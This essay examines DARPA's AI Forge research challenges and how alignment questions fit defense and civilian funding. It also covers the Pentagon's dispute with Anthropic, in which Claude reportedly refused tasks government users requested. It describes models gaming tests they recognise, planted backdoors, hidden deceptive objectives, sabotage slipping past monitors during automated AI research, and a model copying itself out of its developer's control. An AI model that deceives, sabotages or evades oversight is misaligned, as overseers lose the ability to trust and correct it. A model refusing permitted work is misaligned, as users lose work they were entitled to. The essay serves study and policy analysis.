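Suppose an AI agent arranges blood deliveries in 240 steps, such as reading messages, checking stock and booking flights, and at the last step sends the blood to an abandoned post. Using a complete record of the run, the engineers restore the situation after step 120 and let the agent continue from there 20 times. It makes the same mistake 18 times, so the cause probably lies in the first 120 steps. When they restart it after step 60, it makes the mistake only once, so the cause lies between steps 60 and 120. If they keep halving the interval, they will find the step in about eight rounds, or 160 reruns, while testing every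 step would take 4,800. In this example it is step 75, where the agent mistook an old message for a new one.

This search works only for a chance error at a single step. If the agent misreads that message every time, it will fail from step 60 as well, and the engineers have to change the message to find the cause. If its behavior drifts a little at each step, there is no single cause to find. The engineers also need to simulate everything the agent dealt with, including the people who answered it. DARPA therefore wants tools that monitor a system continuously and keep verifiable records of its interactions for investigators to use.

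A successful search identifies the event that triggered the failure, but not why the agent reacted to it as it did. The agent may have misread a date, or it may have learned to prefer posts it had supplied before, and the record could look the same in both cases. The difference matters to alignment researchers because better date-reading would fix only the first problem. To tell the two apart, they would need access to the agent's internals or further tests designed for that purpose.

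The other three challenges in this group are about doing such work at scale and on harder material:

- *Automated interpretability.* How can software generate explanations for different users as models change, without producing fluent accounts that are false? DARPA warns that these could lead to too much trust and even become "a vector for deception". One check would be to ask whether an explanation predicts what the model does on new inputs.
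- *Agents.* How can operators trace how an agent forms goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory? DARPA suggests behavioral "fingerprints" of common failures, which might help investigators trace odd behavior to a particular stage of training.
- *Scientific discovery.* How can people evaluate AI research that exceeds human expertise? An AI might propose an alloy that resists corrosion for 20 years, and nobody can confirm it by waiting.

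The last of these is a standard problem in alignment research called scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people could not do or fully check unaided. DARPA suggests structured advice from experts and AI judges, and wants researchers to test the judges too. Lean can't help with most scientific claims, because they have no formal statement.

### Control: what the operator meant and what a test predicts

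DARPA uses "AI control" to mean techniques for building AI systems that reliably carry out human intent. Many alignment researchers use the term more narrowly, for measures meant to remain effective even if a model is working against its operators. DARPA's usage includes those measures and also much of what these researchers would call alignment.

**Steerability.** In the first control challenge, DARPA describes many AI failures as failures of intent, which differ from ordinary software bugs. These include goal misgeneralization, as with the drone that avoids houses, and goal misspecification, in which the training objective doesn't capture what people want, as when a route planner is rewarded only for on-time deliveries. DARPA asks how to build models that can give evidence of their uncertainty and will defer to people when goals, limits or circumstances change.

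Whether a model should defer depends on the stakes as well as on its confidence. Suppose the route planner puts the probability that its orders permit a shortcut at 90%, and the shortcut would gain 10 points. Deferring to the commander loses 1 point to delay, and the planner then takes the shortcut only if the commander agrees, so deferring gains 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 points on average. If a forbidden shortcut would do 5 points of harm, taking the shortcut without deferring gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 points on average, so the planner should take it. If the harm would be 200 points, the average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, and the planner should defer.

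This works only if the planner is uncertain about the right thing. The drone that learned to avoid houses might be 99% confident, and correct, that there are no houses ahead as it crosses into a zone over farmland. It has no reason to ask anyone, because it has no uncertainty about its goal. Its awareness of uncertainty would have to include uncertainty about what the commander meant. Researchers can check a model's confidence about houses by counting houses, but its confidence about intentions is much harder to check, because people often haven't worked out their intentions in detail.

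**Predictive evaluation.** DARPA asks how to build tests whose results credibly predict an agent's performance on a mission. It objects that today's benchmarks rely on fixed tasks and passive observation, and that capable agents can "game" them once they learn they are being tested, which would undermine any guarantee based on the results. It wants evaluators to also intervene by disrupting the task and seeing what happens.

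Suppose two agents each complete 95% of simulated supply missions. The evaluators then cut the radio link halfway through each mission. One agent still completes 90% of its missions, but the other completes only 40%. To forecast how the agents will perform in the field, the evaluators need to know how often links fail there. If links fail on a tenth of missions, the agents should succeed 94.5% and 89.5% of the time, a difference that many commanders would accept. If links fail on half, the figures are 92.5% and 67.5%.

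To check the test itself, evaluators could write down its forecasts for a dozen agents before a field exercise and compare them with the results. This is practical for everyday performance, but no exercise will provide the comparison for a disaster expected once in 100,000 missions, so DARPA asks separately for ways to estimate the risk of rare, catastrophic failures. It also asks for tests that probe for deception and for goal drift, a gradual change in what an agent pursues. An agent that hides its aims would be the hardest to forecast. DARPA wants test results to be only one part of an assurance case that also includes interpretability, monitoring and containment.

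The remaining control challenges ask more practical questions:

- *Provenance.* How can people keep track of where each part of an AI system came from and what has changed, even when other AI systems made some of the parts?
- *Containment.* How can engineers set verifiable limits on what an agent does, and on what information it passes on, without making it useless for the mission?
- *Intervention.* How can an agent be brought back on course quickly while it is working?

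The report's plainest statement about alignment is in the containment challenge, where DARPA tells researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy. It gives "internal misalignment" as a basic reason, meaning learned goals that diverge from the operator's intent. It also mentions an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior". In ANSR's solicitation, four years earlier, the danger was mostly a network that made mistakes.

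### Robustness: an enemy who adapts

The third group of challenges continues GARD's earlier work on deceptive inputs, but with more capable attackers. DARPA asks how systems can withstand corrupted training data and attackers who learn from each attempt, and how groups of AI agents can withstand an enemy taking over some of their members. It also asks how to secure models that keep learning in service, and how to measure robustness well enough to decide whether to deploy a system.

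The first of these questions overlaps with alignment. Corrupted data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to pursue a different goal would look much the same to a tester. DARPA wants researchers to develop behavioral tests that reveal backdoors when nobody can find the corrupted data, and such tests might also reveal some misaligned goals. The analogy has limits, because an attacker picks a specific trigger, while a goal learned by accident may have no single condition that brings it out.

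DARPA holds that the benefits of continual learning, in which a model adapts during a mission, outweigh the risks, so researchers should make such models secure rather than debate whether to use them. Many engineers would object that this gives up the most useful fact about a tested system, which is that it hasn't changed since it was tested. DARPA argues that periodic retraining is often too slow in combat. Even if that is true, a model that adapts during a mission would need the kind of continual assurance that Assured Autonomy proposed.

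### Fifteen challenges become nine

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and a second report, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, was out by late November 2026. It lists nine challenges in four groups. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new challenge titles are broader than the old ones, so the matches in the right-hand column are approximate.

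| Group | Challenge in the second cycle | Closest challenges in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failure | Causal interpretability; agents |
| Interpretability | Establish causal accountability | Causal interpretability; long-horizon failures |
| Control | Enforce authorized bounds | Containment; intervention |
| Control | Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Steerability |
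| Control | Control autonomous R&D and experimentation | None; containment mentioned it as an application |
| Robustness | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Adaptive attackers; groups of agents |
| Robustness | Sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | Corrupted data; continual learning |
| Assurance | Verify scientific outputs of AI that exceeds human expertise | Scientific discovery |
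| Assurance | Maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Predictive evaluation; robustness benchmarks; provenance |

The clearest addition is the control of autonomous research. The first report discussed AI scientists only as something to contain and evaluate. Now GovSignals asks whether people can keep "effective authority" over agents as automated AI capabilities grow. The title could cover an AI that improves other AI systems as well as one that runs chemistry experiments. Including AI research is plausible, because the first report had already counted artificial intelligence among the sciences that AI might advance. It would bring DARPA close to one of the main worries in alignment research, that AI could do most AI research before anyone knows how to supervise it.

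Assurance is now its own group, made up of work previously spread across the other three. This makes sense because test results, causal explanations and proofs about barriers are all evidence that somebody has to combine into a single argument. The phrase "over time" reflects the fact that such an argument goes out of date.

Neither automated interpretability nor the use of interpretability to extract new scientific knowledge from models has an obvious successor. The remaining interpretability work is about detecting failures early, finding their causes and correcting them. This aim is narrower than understanding a model and easier to test. Its usefulness for alignment depends on how researchers interpret "emerging failure". A model with the wrong goal may perform perfectly for years before it meets a situation where the goal matters. The challenge covers this problem, one of the hardest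 in the field, only if DARPA counts such a goal as an emerging failure and doesn't limit the term to declining performance.

### The position in December 2026

GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reports that the first cycle had closed by the end of August. At about that time, GovSignals listed no active projects, no published results and 129 participating universities, including MIT, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, West Point and many that have never been centers of alignment research. DARPA does not appear to have named any winners since.

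The second cycle's timing is also unclear. On November 25, GovSignals still said it would publish the next schedule on October 23, which had already passed. The company may have released the schedule only to forum members, or the schedule may be late.

AI Forge has so far produced two lists of problems and a large membership. DARPA revised the challenges before any project could have reported results, so the changes must reflect new priorities or advances elsewhere. A team that started work in December 2026 would finish around the end of 2027. By then, DARPA should have revised the challenges at least once more.

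Marge contrasts this pace with the government's usual multi-year purchasing. Frequent revision suits a field in which models go out of date within months. Without it, a program can end up testing outdated models, as AI Quantified's plan to use Llama and Phi-2 shows. But a year is short for basic research, and the teams have to hire people and arrange access to models within it. Projects that build a benchmark or adapt an existing method are more likely to have something to demonstrate after 12 months than projects that try to establish how causal mechanisms behave across models. Benchmarks and adapted methods would be useful, but the challenge DARPA put first depends on the research into causal mechanisms.

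### Do companies neglect these problems?

In the report, DARPA justifies the program by arguing that the challenges remain underfunded and underexplored because they lack immediate commercial payoff and are not the primary focus of private industry. Marge put it more strongly, telling researchers that the market "will not solve this organically."

Companies have done some of the best-known work on several of the challenges closest to alignment. Google DeepMind researchers published an early paper on goal misgeneralization in 2022. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is the kind of causal test DARPA is asking for. The same month, Anthropic described training a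 model to pursue a hidden objective and having four teams look for it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. In September 2025, OpenAI and the nonprofit Apollo Research reported on how models' behavior changes when they recognize a test.

The report even seems to rely on company research for its warning that a small, constant number of corrupted files may be enough to plant a backdoor, however large the training set. Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published that finding in October 2025, after using about 250 documents to plant backdoors in models of very different sizes.

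Companies also have commercial reasons to do this work. A business that lets an agent manage its accounts wants it to follow instructions, ask when in doubt and resist manipulation. DARPA is right that the problems are unsolved. The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas answer reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But that doesn't necessarily mean the problems are neglected, and the report gives no figures on what companies spend or publish. It relies mainly on the consensus at the January workshop, where the companies stood to gain from agreeing that the public should pay.

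The claim is more convincing for problems that mainly affect the buyer. When an agent fails, its developer can examine the model's internals, but the military unit that used it usually can't. Developers have little reason to build tools that would help customers prove them at fault, so it makes sense to spend public money on ways to investigate failures without that access. Public funding also makes sense for agents that handle data at several classification levels, and for producing evidence that a certifying official could accept, because few commercial customers need either and those who do may not pay enough to attract a company.

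Public funding can also be justified even if the field isn't neglected, because companies choose which of their models to study and which results to publish, and they can reassign a team when priorities change. University researchers with an open license can repeat a company's experiments on other models and publish whatever they find. DARPA offers companies the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems, which could weaken that independence. The companies helped define the challenges, they advise the program, and the teams will need access to their models. The program's public rules cover the licensing of results in detail, but they don't specify whether a company could withdraw access from a team that found something embarrassing.

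## Which alignment questions the defense rationale covers and which it leaves out

AI Forge's published challenges include several alignment questions that DARPA wants to fund, such as how to prevent goal misgeneralization and how to detect backdoors. The list doesn't show whether other alignment questions would qualify, but researchers can infer a lot from DARPA's solicitations, which show what a proposal has to argue and how DARPA will judge the work.

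### Four conditions for defense money

The calls for AI Quantified, ASIMOV and AI Forge together imply four conditions, though this is an interpretation, and DARPA has not adopted the conditions as a test.

1. *Would the failure harm a mission?* In the AI Forge report, DARPA argued from systems that work where lives are at stake and act faster than people can oversee them. A problem that never affects a mission has no place in that argument.
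2. *Is the operator's intent an acceptable standard of success?* In AI Forge, DARPA wants evidence of a model's "inherent adherence to operator intent".
3. *Can a team show progress before the money runs out?* Teams have 12 months in AI Forge and 18-month phases in AI Quantified.
4. *Would a defense user adopt the result?* For AI Quantified, DARPA judged proposals partly on whether the team could pass its technology on in a way that would "enhance U.S. defense".

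The condition about the operator's intent is the hardest to get around. Researchers can split a long project into shorter ones and can often find a military example of a civilian problem. But a program that asks whether the operator is right can't define success without taking a side. DARPA takes a side at the end of the AI Forge report, where it hopes for AI that is "aligned with our national security interests".

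### Eleven questions

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published a detailed alignment agenda for the Alignment Project, an international fund it leads. The fund opened in July 2025, a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The first seven questions in the table come from UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, *Interpretability*, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* and *Cognitive Science*. The last four are familiar questions in AI ethics that a technical agenda doesn't cover.

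| Question | Harms a mission? | Operator's intent as standard? | Progress in time? | Defense user would adopt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does a model that behaved well in training pursue the wrong goal elsewhere? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside |
| Can training remove a hidden backdoor? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside |
| Can a model hold back when unsure and still learn from hard cases? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside |
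| Can software find the cause of odd behavior inside a model? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Inside |
| Can people tell when a model is deceiving them? | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes, if false alarms are rare | Contested |
| Can people supervise a model that knows more than they do? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Contested |
| Can people safely let AI do AI research? | Indirectly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Contested |
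| Whose values should an AI follow? | No | No | No | No | Outside |
| Which lawful orders should an AI refuse? | No | No | Partly | No | Outside |
| How should an AI treat people outside the chain of command? | Sometimes | Only as far as law and orders go | Partly | Partly | Mostly outside |
| Can an AI have interests that matter morally? | No | No | No | No | Outside |

The first four are close to challenges on AI Forge's list, so a researcher could take much the same proposal to either funder. UK AISI adds some complications that a military buyer would also care about. A model that declines to answer when unsure is safer, but the cases it declines are then left out of its training, and it may never learn to handle them. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately hostile inputs, made a backdoor worse in some experiments, and UK AISI wants to know how general that result is.

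The defense rationale supports research on finding and fixing such failures better than research on why training produces them. UK AISI also asks at what stage of training a model acquires its goals, how much depends on the random numbers it starts from, and whether developers could forecast that a model will start to scheme. The answers would mainly help whoever trains the model. For the most capable models that is a company, and a military unit gets the finished product. A theory of training is therefore hard to justify by its use to the military, even though it might prevent more failures than any test the unit could run.

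### Deception

Evaluation awareness can undermine all the test evidence in an assurance case, and AI Forge calls for tests that probe for deception. It is less clear whether a team can show progress in a year.

Researchers build "model organisms", models they deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can study deception without waiting for a model to deceive a commander. One team might train a logistics agent to report false fuel levels only after 200 steps, and a second team would look for the fault, as in Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective. UK AISI asks for much the same kind of exercise, including versions where the searchers have full access to the model's weights. One round of such an exercise would easily fit into an AI Forge project.

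Finding a fault that people planted in a model is weaker evidence that a method would catch a model that learned to deceive on its own, because such a model may hide the fault differently. UK AISI lists as open questions whether lie detectors that work on weaker models also work on stronger ones, and whether they get worse when developers train models against them. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* calls it risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only safeguard, but says it is very hard to see a path to high-confidence alignment without working lie detection.

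Deception can also make a given error rate more dangerous. Some proposed training methods aim to prove that a model will be honest in all but a small share of cases, and UK AISI asks how to limit what the model can do in the remaining cases. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions on a mission, 20 of them critical, and gets 0.1% of its actions wrong. If those ten errors fall at random, there is about a 2% chance that any of them hits a critical action. If the agent can choose where to fail, all ten errors can hit critical actions.

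Armed forces routinely deceive their enemies, so the mission-assurance rationale calls for a model that never deceives its own side, which is a weaker requirement than honesty. UK AISI asks whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that any deceptive system would have to use. A detector that relied on one might also flag a drone that broadcasts a false position on orders. A defense program would therefore have to work out whom the model is deceiving, a problem that a civilian funder could avoid by asking for honesty toward everyone.

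The defense rationale still covers deception, because a military that can't trust its tests of an AI system has little other basis for trusting the system. A program can fund deception detectors and try them on current models, but the question of whether they will work on later models will remain after the program ends.

### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors

UK AISI asks how training on human judgments can make a model's output good when the judges, and any AI assistants they use, are less expert than the model. The judges might give more weight to confident ratings, pool their opinions, discuss cases before rating them, or watch two copies of the model argue.

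Armed forces could run into this problem soon. For example, an intelligence analyst might receive an AI's assessment of 10,000 messages in a language the analyst can't read. DARPA also put AI that exceeds human expertise on both of its AI Forge lists. This counts against the objection that the systems alignment researchers worry about most, those far beyond any human, are too remote from today's missions.

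Researchers can measure progress on debate with questions that experts can answer and the judges can't. If, hypothetically, judges were right 55% of the time alone, 60% with ordinary AI advice and 75% after watching a debate, the debate would have helped. Real results have been less encouraging. UK AISI reports that benefits beyond a minimal two-turn exchange have been hard to demonstrate even with frontier models. In earlier trials with people, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

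When a system is better than every expert, nobody has known correct answers to check its work against. Researchers have to assume that a method that helps a layperson judge an expert will also help an expert judge the system. A defense program can fund experiments where the correct answers are known, because analysts could use the results. But the assumption needs theoretical support, which is harder to demonstrate to a governing council after 12 months.

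### AI that does AI research

UK AISI thinks people may come to rely heavily on AI for work such as alignment research. It warns that systems able to do such work may already be able to cause catastrophic harm, and that a single error in automated AI research could let a model copy itself out of its developer's control. It also wants its grantees to build data sets of realistic alignment problems that might arise in automated research.

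Auditing is one practical difficulty. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 changes to the software that trains a new model, and five of them are sabotage. A monitor catches four of the five and also flags 1% of the harmless changes. People then have to review about 104 changes in code they didn't write, and only four of those changes are sabotage. UK AISI wants trials of how well people do such reviews, since it is hard to stay alert when nearly every change is harmless.

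Autonomous research is indirectly linked to a military mission, because it happens inside a company long before anyone deploys the result. But if an AI writes code or training data for a military model, its errors can reach the battlefield, and AI Forge's work on provenance addresses that risk. The second AI Forge list also includes the control of autonomous research.

However, the operator's intent is a poor standard for an AI system that does AI research. The operator, a company or agency, may want better models as fast as possible. A system that delivered them would fulfill that intent perfectly even if it left everyone else no time to prepare. The defense rationale therefore covers auditing AI research for sabotage, but not deciding how fast that research should go. Because DARPA's mission includes creating technological surprise, the agency is badly placed to fund research that might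 support slowing down.

### Where the operator's intent is not enough

UK AISI's work on human judges assumes that a model's output has a quality people could in theory know, so it also leaves aside whose values define a good result. DARPA's value-matching programs turned part of that question into a measurement of how closely an AI resembles a chosen person or policy, but somebody still has to choose that person or policy. CoVar (2026) announced another DARPA contract for this kind of work, which it expects to speed up the adoption of AI.

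The defense rationale partly covers the treatment of outsiders. The law of war and the rules of engagement protect civilians, so a weapon that violates those rules fails its specification. But a supply drone that flies low over a refugee camp breaks no rule. DARPA could reasonably fund a system that detects the camp and alerts the commander, but testing drones will not resolve the moral question of what the commander then owes the people there.

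Research on the moral status of AI meets none of the conditions. The drone would deliver the blood whether or not anything in it could suffer, and evidence that something in it could suffer might give the military a reason to use the drone less.

Refusal is more complicated because the defense case for it depends on whether the order is lawful. Military personnel have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and an armed force has good reason to want an AI that won't help a soldier commit a crime. A defense department can accept the law as a standard that overrides the operator. But a company that trains a model to refuse lawful uses is putting its own judgment ahead of the buyer's, and in 2026 the Pentagon treated such limits as a security risk.

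### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department started using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government users. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

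The talks failed, and in early March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in defense work.

Part of the government's case is that the law and elected officials decide what the military may do, and that a supplier has no veto. After the government won in September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

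The other part is an argument about assurance. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court noted that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure how the model would perform. The court thought it reasonable to worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

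Anthropic argues that Congress aimed the law at hostile foreign actors, and that the court's reading could apply it to every government contractor. It also argues that the department skipped required steps and retaliated against the company for its statements about AI safety. It says that if the ruling stands, US companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, agreed that Congress had in mind threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

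The courts have split because the department made two designations under different laws. One law requires that an "adversary" be involved. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under that law and found that it also violated the First Amendment. The other law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. The majority held that "manipulate" doesn't require bad intent, so training restrictions into a model can count. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views.

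Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stands for now, and on November 20 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). Those limits are broader than the two that Anthropic describes in its petition.

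The assurance argument has force, because a unit that can't predict when its software will refuse doesn't have justified confidence in it. But the argument only supports requiring that refusals be predictable, which a model can satisfy while still refusing some tasks. Pilots use aircraft that can't fly in icy conditions, because the limit is in the manual and they can plan around it. If a model reliably kept to two written limits, engineers could put those limits in its specification and use something else for the excluded tasks. For this to work with Claude, its refusals would have to be more predictable than the ones government users reportedly ran into.

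Many alignment researchers would also prefer an AI that defers to people over one that refuses on the basis of its own judgment, because the latter is harder to correct when that judgment is wrong. But a soldier who won't fire on a crowd is a check on whoever gave the order. Machines that obeyed every lawful order would remove that check, and a government could change the law to permit such an order.

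A defense program can pay for research into how reliably a model keeps to limits the department has accepted, but after this dispute a university team would be unwise to ask it for money to study limits the department has rejected. Some of the same techniques could also help remove the rejected limits. For example, UK AISI wants finer control over when models refuse, partly so that evaluators can test for dangerous abilities without the model declining. A buyer who held the weights could use the same control to switch off refusals the developer added for safety.

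### Objections to defense funding

One objection is that defense funding promotes adoption more than safety. AI Forge's founding hypothesis is about faster adoption, and a team that wants another contract has little reason to advise the military against using a system. Yet a DARPA-funded team in the ASIMOV program recommended against deploying its simulated drone near civilians. Civilian funders want adoption too. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* presents alignment as a condition for enjoying AI's benefits and offers private investment for commercial alignment products. A better test of any funder is whether it will publish a finding that a system isn't ready.

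Critics also object that defense agencies favor short, measurable work. This is true of AI Forge, but the Pentagon also funds longer research. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that 20 university teams will share $150 million over five years for basic science. The projects it describes, on quantum optics and heat-resistant materials, show that a defense agency can wait five years for a result, but not that it would do so for alignment.

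Restrictions on publication and staff are a more serious problem for alignment research because the field is so international. For AI Quantified, DARPA expected not to restrict fundamental research, but it kept "sole discretion" to decide which research is fundamental. Foreign organizations could take part if they complied with export controls and security rules. DARPA also assesses senior researchers for the risk of undue foreign influence before awarding a research grant.

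In January 2026 Michael ordered stronger protections for defense-funded research, and he later promised in a department release to keep "ruthlessly securing taxpayer-funded research from foreign exploitation" (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*). AI Forge's citizenship and residency rule for lead researchers excludes many people who could do the work. A group with many foreign students would have to consider whether a rule could change halfway through a student's doctorate.

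The last objection is that the research can make AI more capable, or more dangerous when its controller misuses it. A weapon that follows its operator's intent more reliably is safer for the operator but may be more dangerous for everyone else. DARPA's decision to pursue models that keep learning in combat shows how the need for performance can decide a safety question in advance. Civilian alignment work has the same problem, since the methods that taught language models to follow instructions also made them much more useful products. Detection work carries less risk because a tool that finds a backdoor adds few abilities to a model.

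The replies to these objections are strongest where the results are open. In AI Quantified, DARPA urged teams to use liberal licenses and public code repositories. A civilian laboratory can then reuse a method whatever DARPA's reason for funding it, though openness doesn't help with questions that nobody studied.

Access to companies' models is a good reason to join AI Forge, because few universities could get it alone. The dispute over how the military may use Anthropic's models may reduce the value of that access. If the ban on Anthropic's products in defense work extends to AI Forge's university teams, they won't be able to use the program's money to study Claude, including whether it is safe.

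According to AI Forge's announcement on LessWrong, alignment research has to reach government and military systems. This is the best reason for taking the money. Armed forces will use AI whether or not alignment researchers help them. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed. Researchers who stay away leave those systems to people who know less about how models fail. The argument supports research on goal misgeneralization, backdoors and deception, because military operators want to eliminate these problems too. It does not support research on models refusing lawful orders, which the Pentagon does not want to adopt.

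### What other funders ask for

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, also funds work on dependable AI but doesn't require a mission. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares frontier AI development to alchemy and welcomes proposals that don't exactly match any of its questions if they serve the same scientific purpose. Its first aim is to find out why models learn goals that fail in new situations despite their developers' safety work (Schmidt Sciences). The other aims are measurements and interventions that generalize, and oversight of superhuman systems and groups of agents, according to Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*.

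Two of the contested questions in the table, deception and the supervision of more capable systems, are thus among Schmidt's main interests. A separate Schmidt pilot is entirely about detecting deceptive behavior and steering models away from it. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a contest in which one group of researchers looks for deceptive behavior without knowing in advance what it is. The results of such a contest are as measurable as anything DARPA asks for. Schmidt also wants tools that outperform existing baselines, and may invest much more if the pilot goes well (Schmidt Sciences).

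The UK's selection criteria look a lot like DARPA's. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for work that is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, by a team likely to deliver. It prefers ideas that go beyond incremental improvement, and payments are monthly and tied to milestones. The criteria differ in what counts as relevant. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security", and how to build systems that don't attempt to. This standard covers cases that AI Forge's does not, because an action could endanger everyone and still be exactly what an operator wanted.

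The Cooperative AI Foundation's call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, partly funded by Schmidt, covers risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Its terms differ from AI Forge's mainly in who may apply.

| Program | Award | Length | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge, first cycle | Up to $1.5 million | 1 year | US universities in the forum |
| Alignment Project, first round | £50,000 to £1 million | Varies by project | Academic, nonprofit and commercial teams in any country |
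| Schmidt, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million | 1 to 3 years | Worldwide |
| Schmidt, interpretability pilot | $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 years | Worldwide |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 2 years | Worldwide |

Civilian projects often last longer than AI Forge projects, but seldom longer than the 36 months of AI Quantified or expMath. The Schmidt figures come from Schmidt Sciences and two listings of its calls for proposals, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* and *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*.

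The funding is also similar. The Department of War lists AI Forge at $40 million, and the Alignment Project awarded over £27 million (about $36 million) to more than 60 projects. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 42 countries. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study the rules and institutions around AI systems, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the outcome of training more predictable. Neither project would have an obvious military user within a year.

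Civilian funders have interests too. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also backers. UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate, whereas DARPA drew its AI Forge challenges partly from a consensus of companies and officials. But neither UK AISI nor Schmidt has made the table's last four questions a main aim. Work on those questions needs money for law, philosophy and public debate, and researchers wouldn't get that money just by giving up defense funding.

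Civilian funding is not always steadier than defense funding. UK AISI had planned to reopen the Alignment Project to applicants in summer 2026. It now describes a similar program that year as unlikely on its website, but it expects to offer other academic grants.
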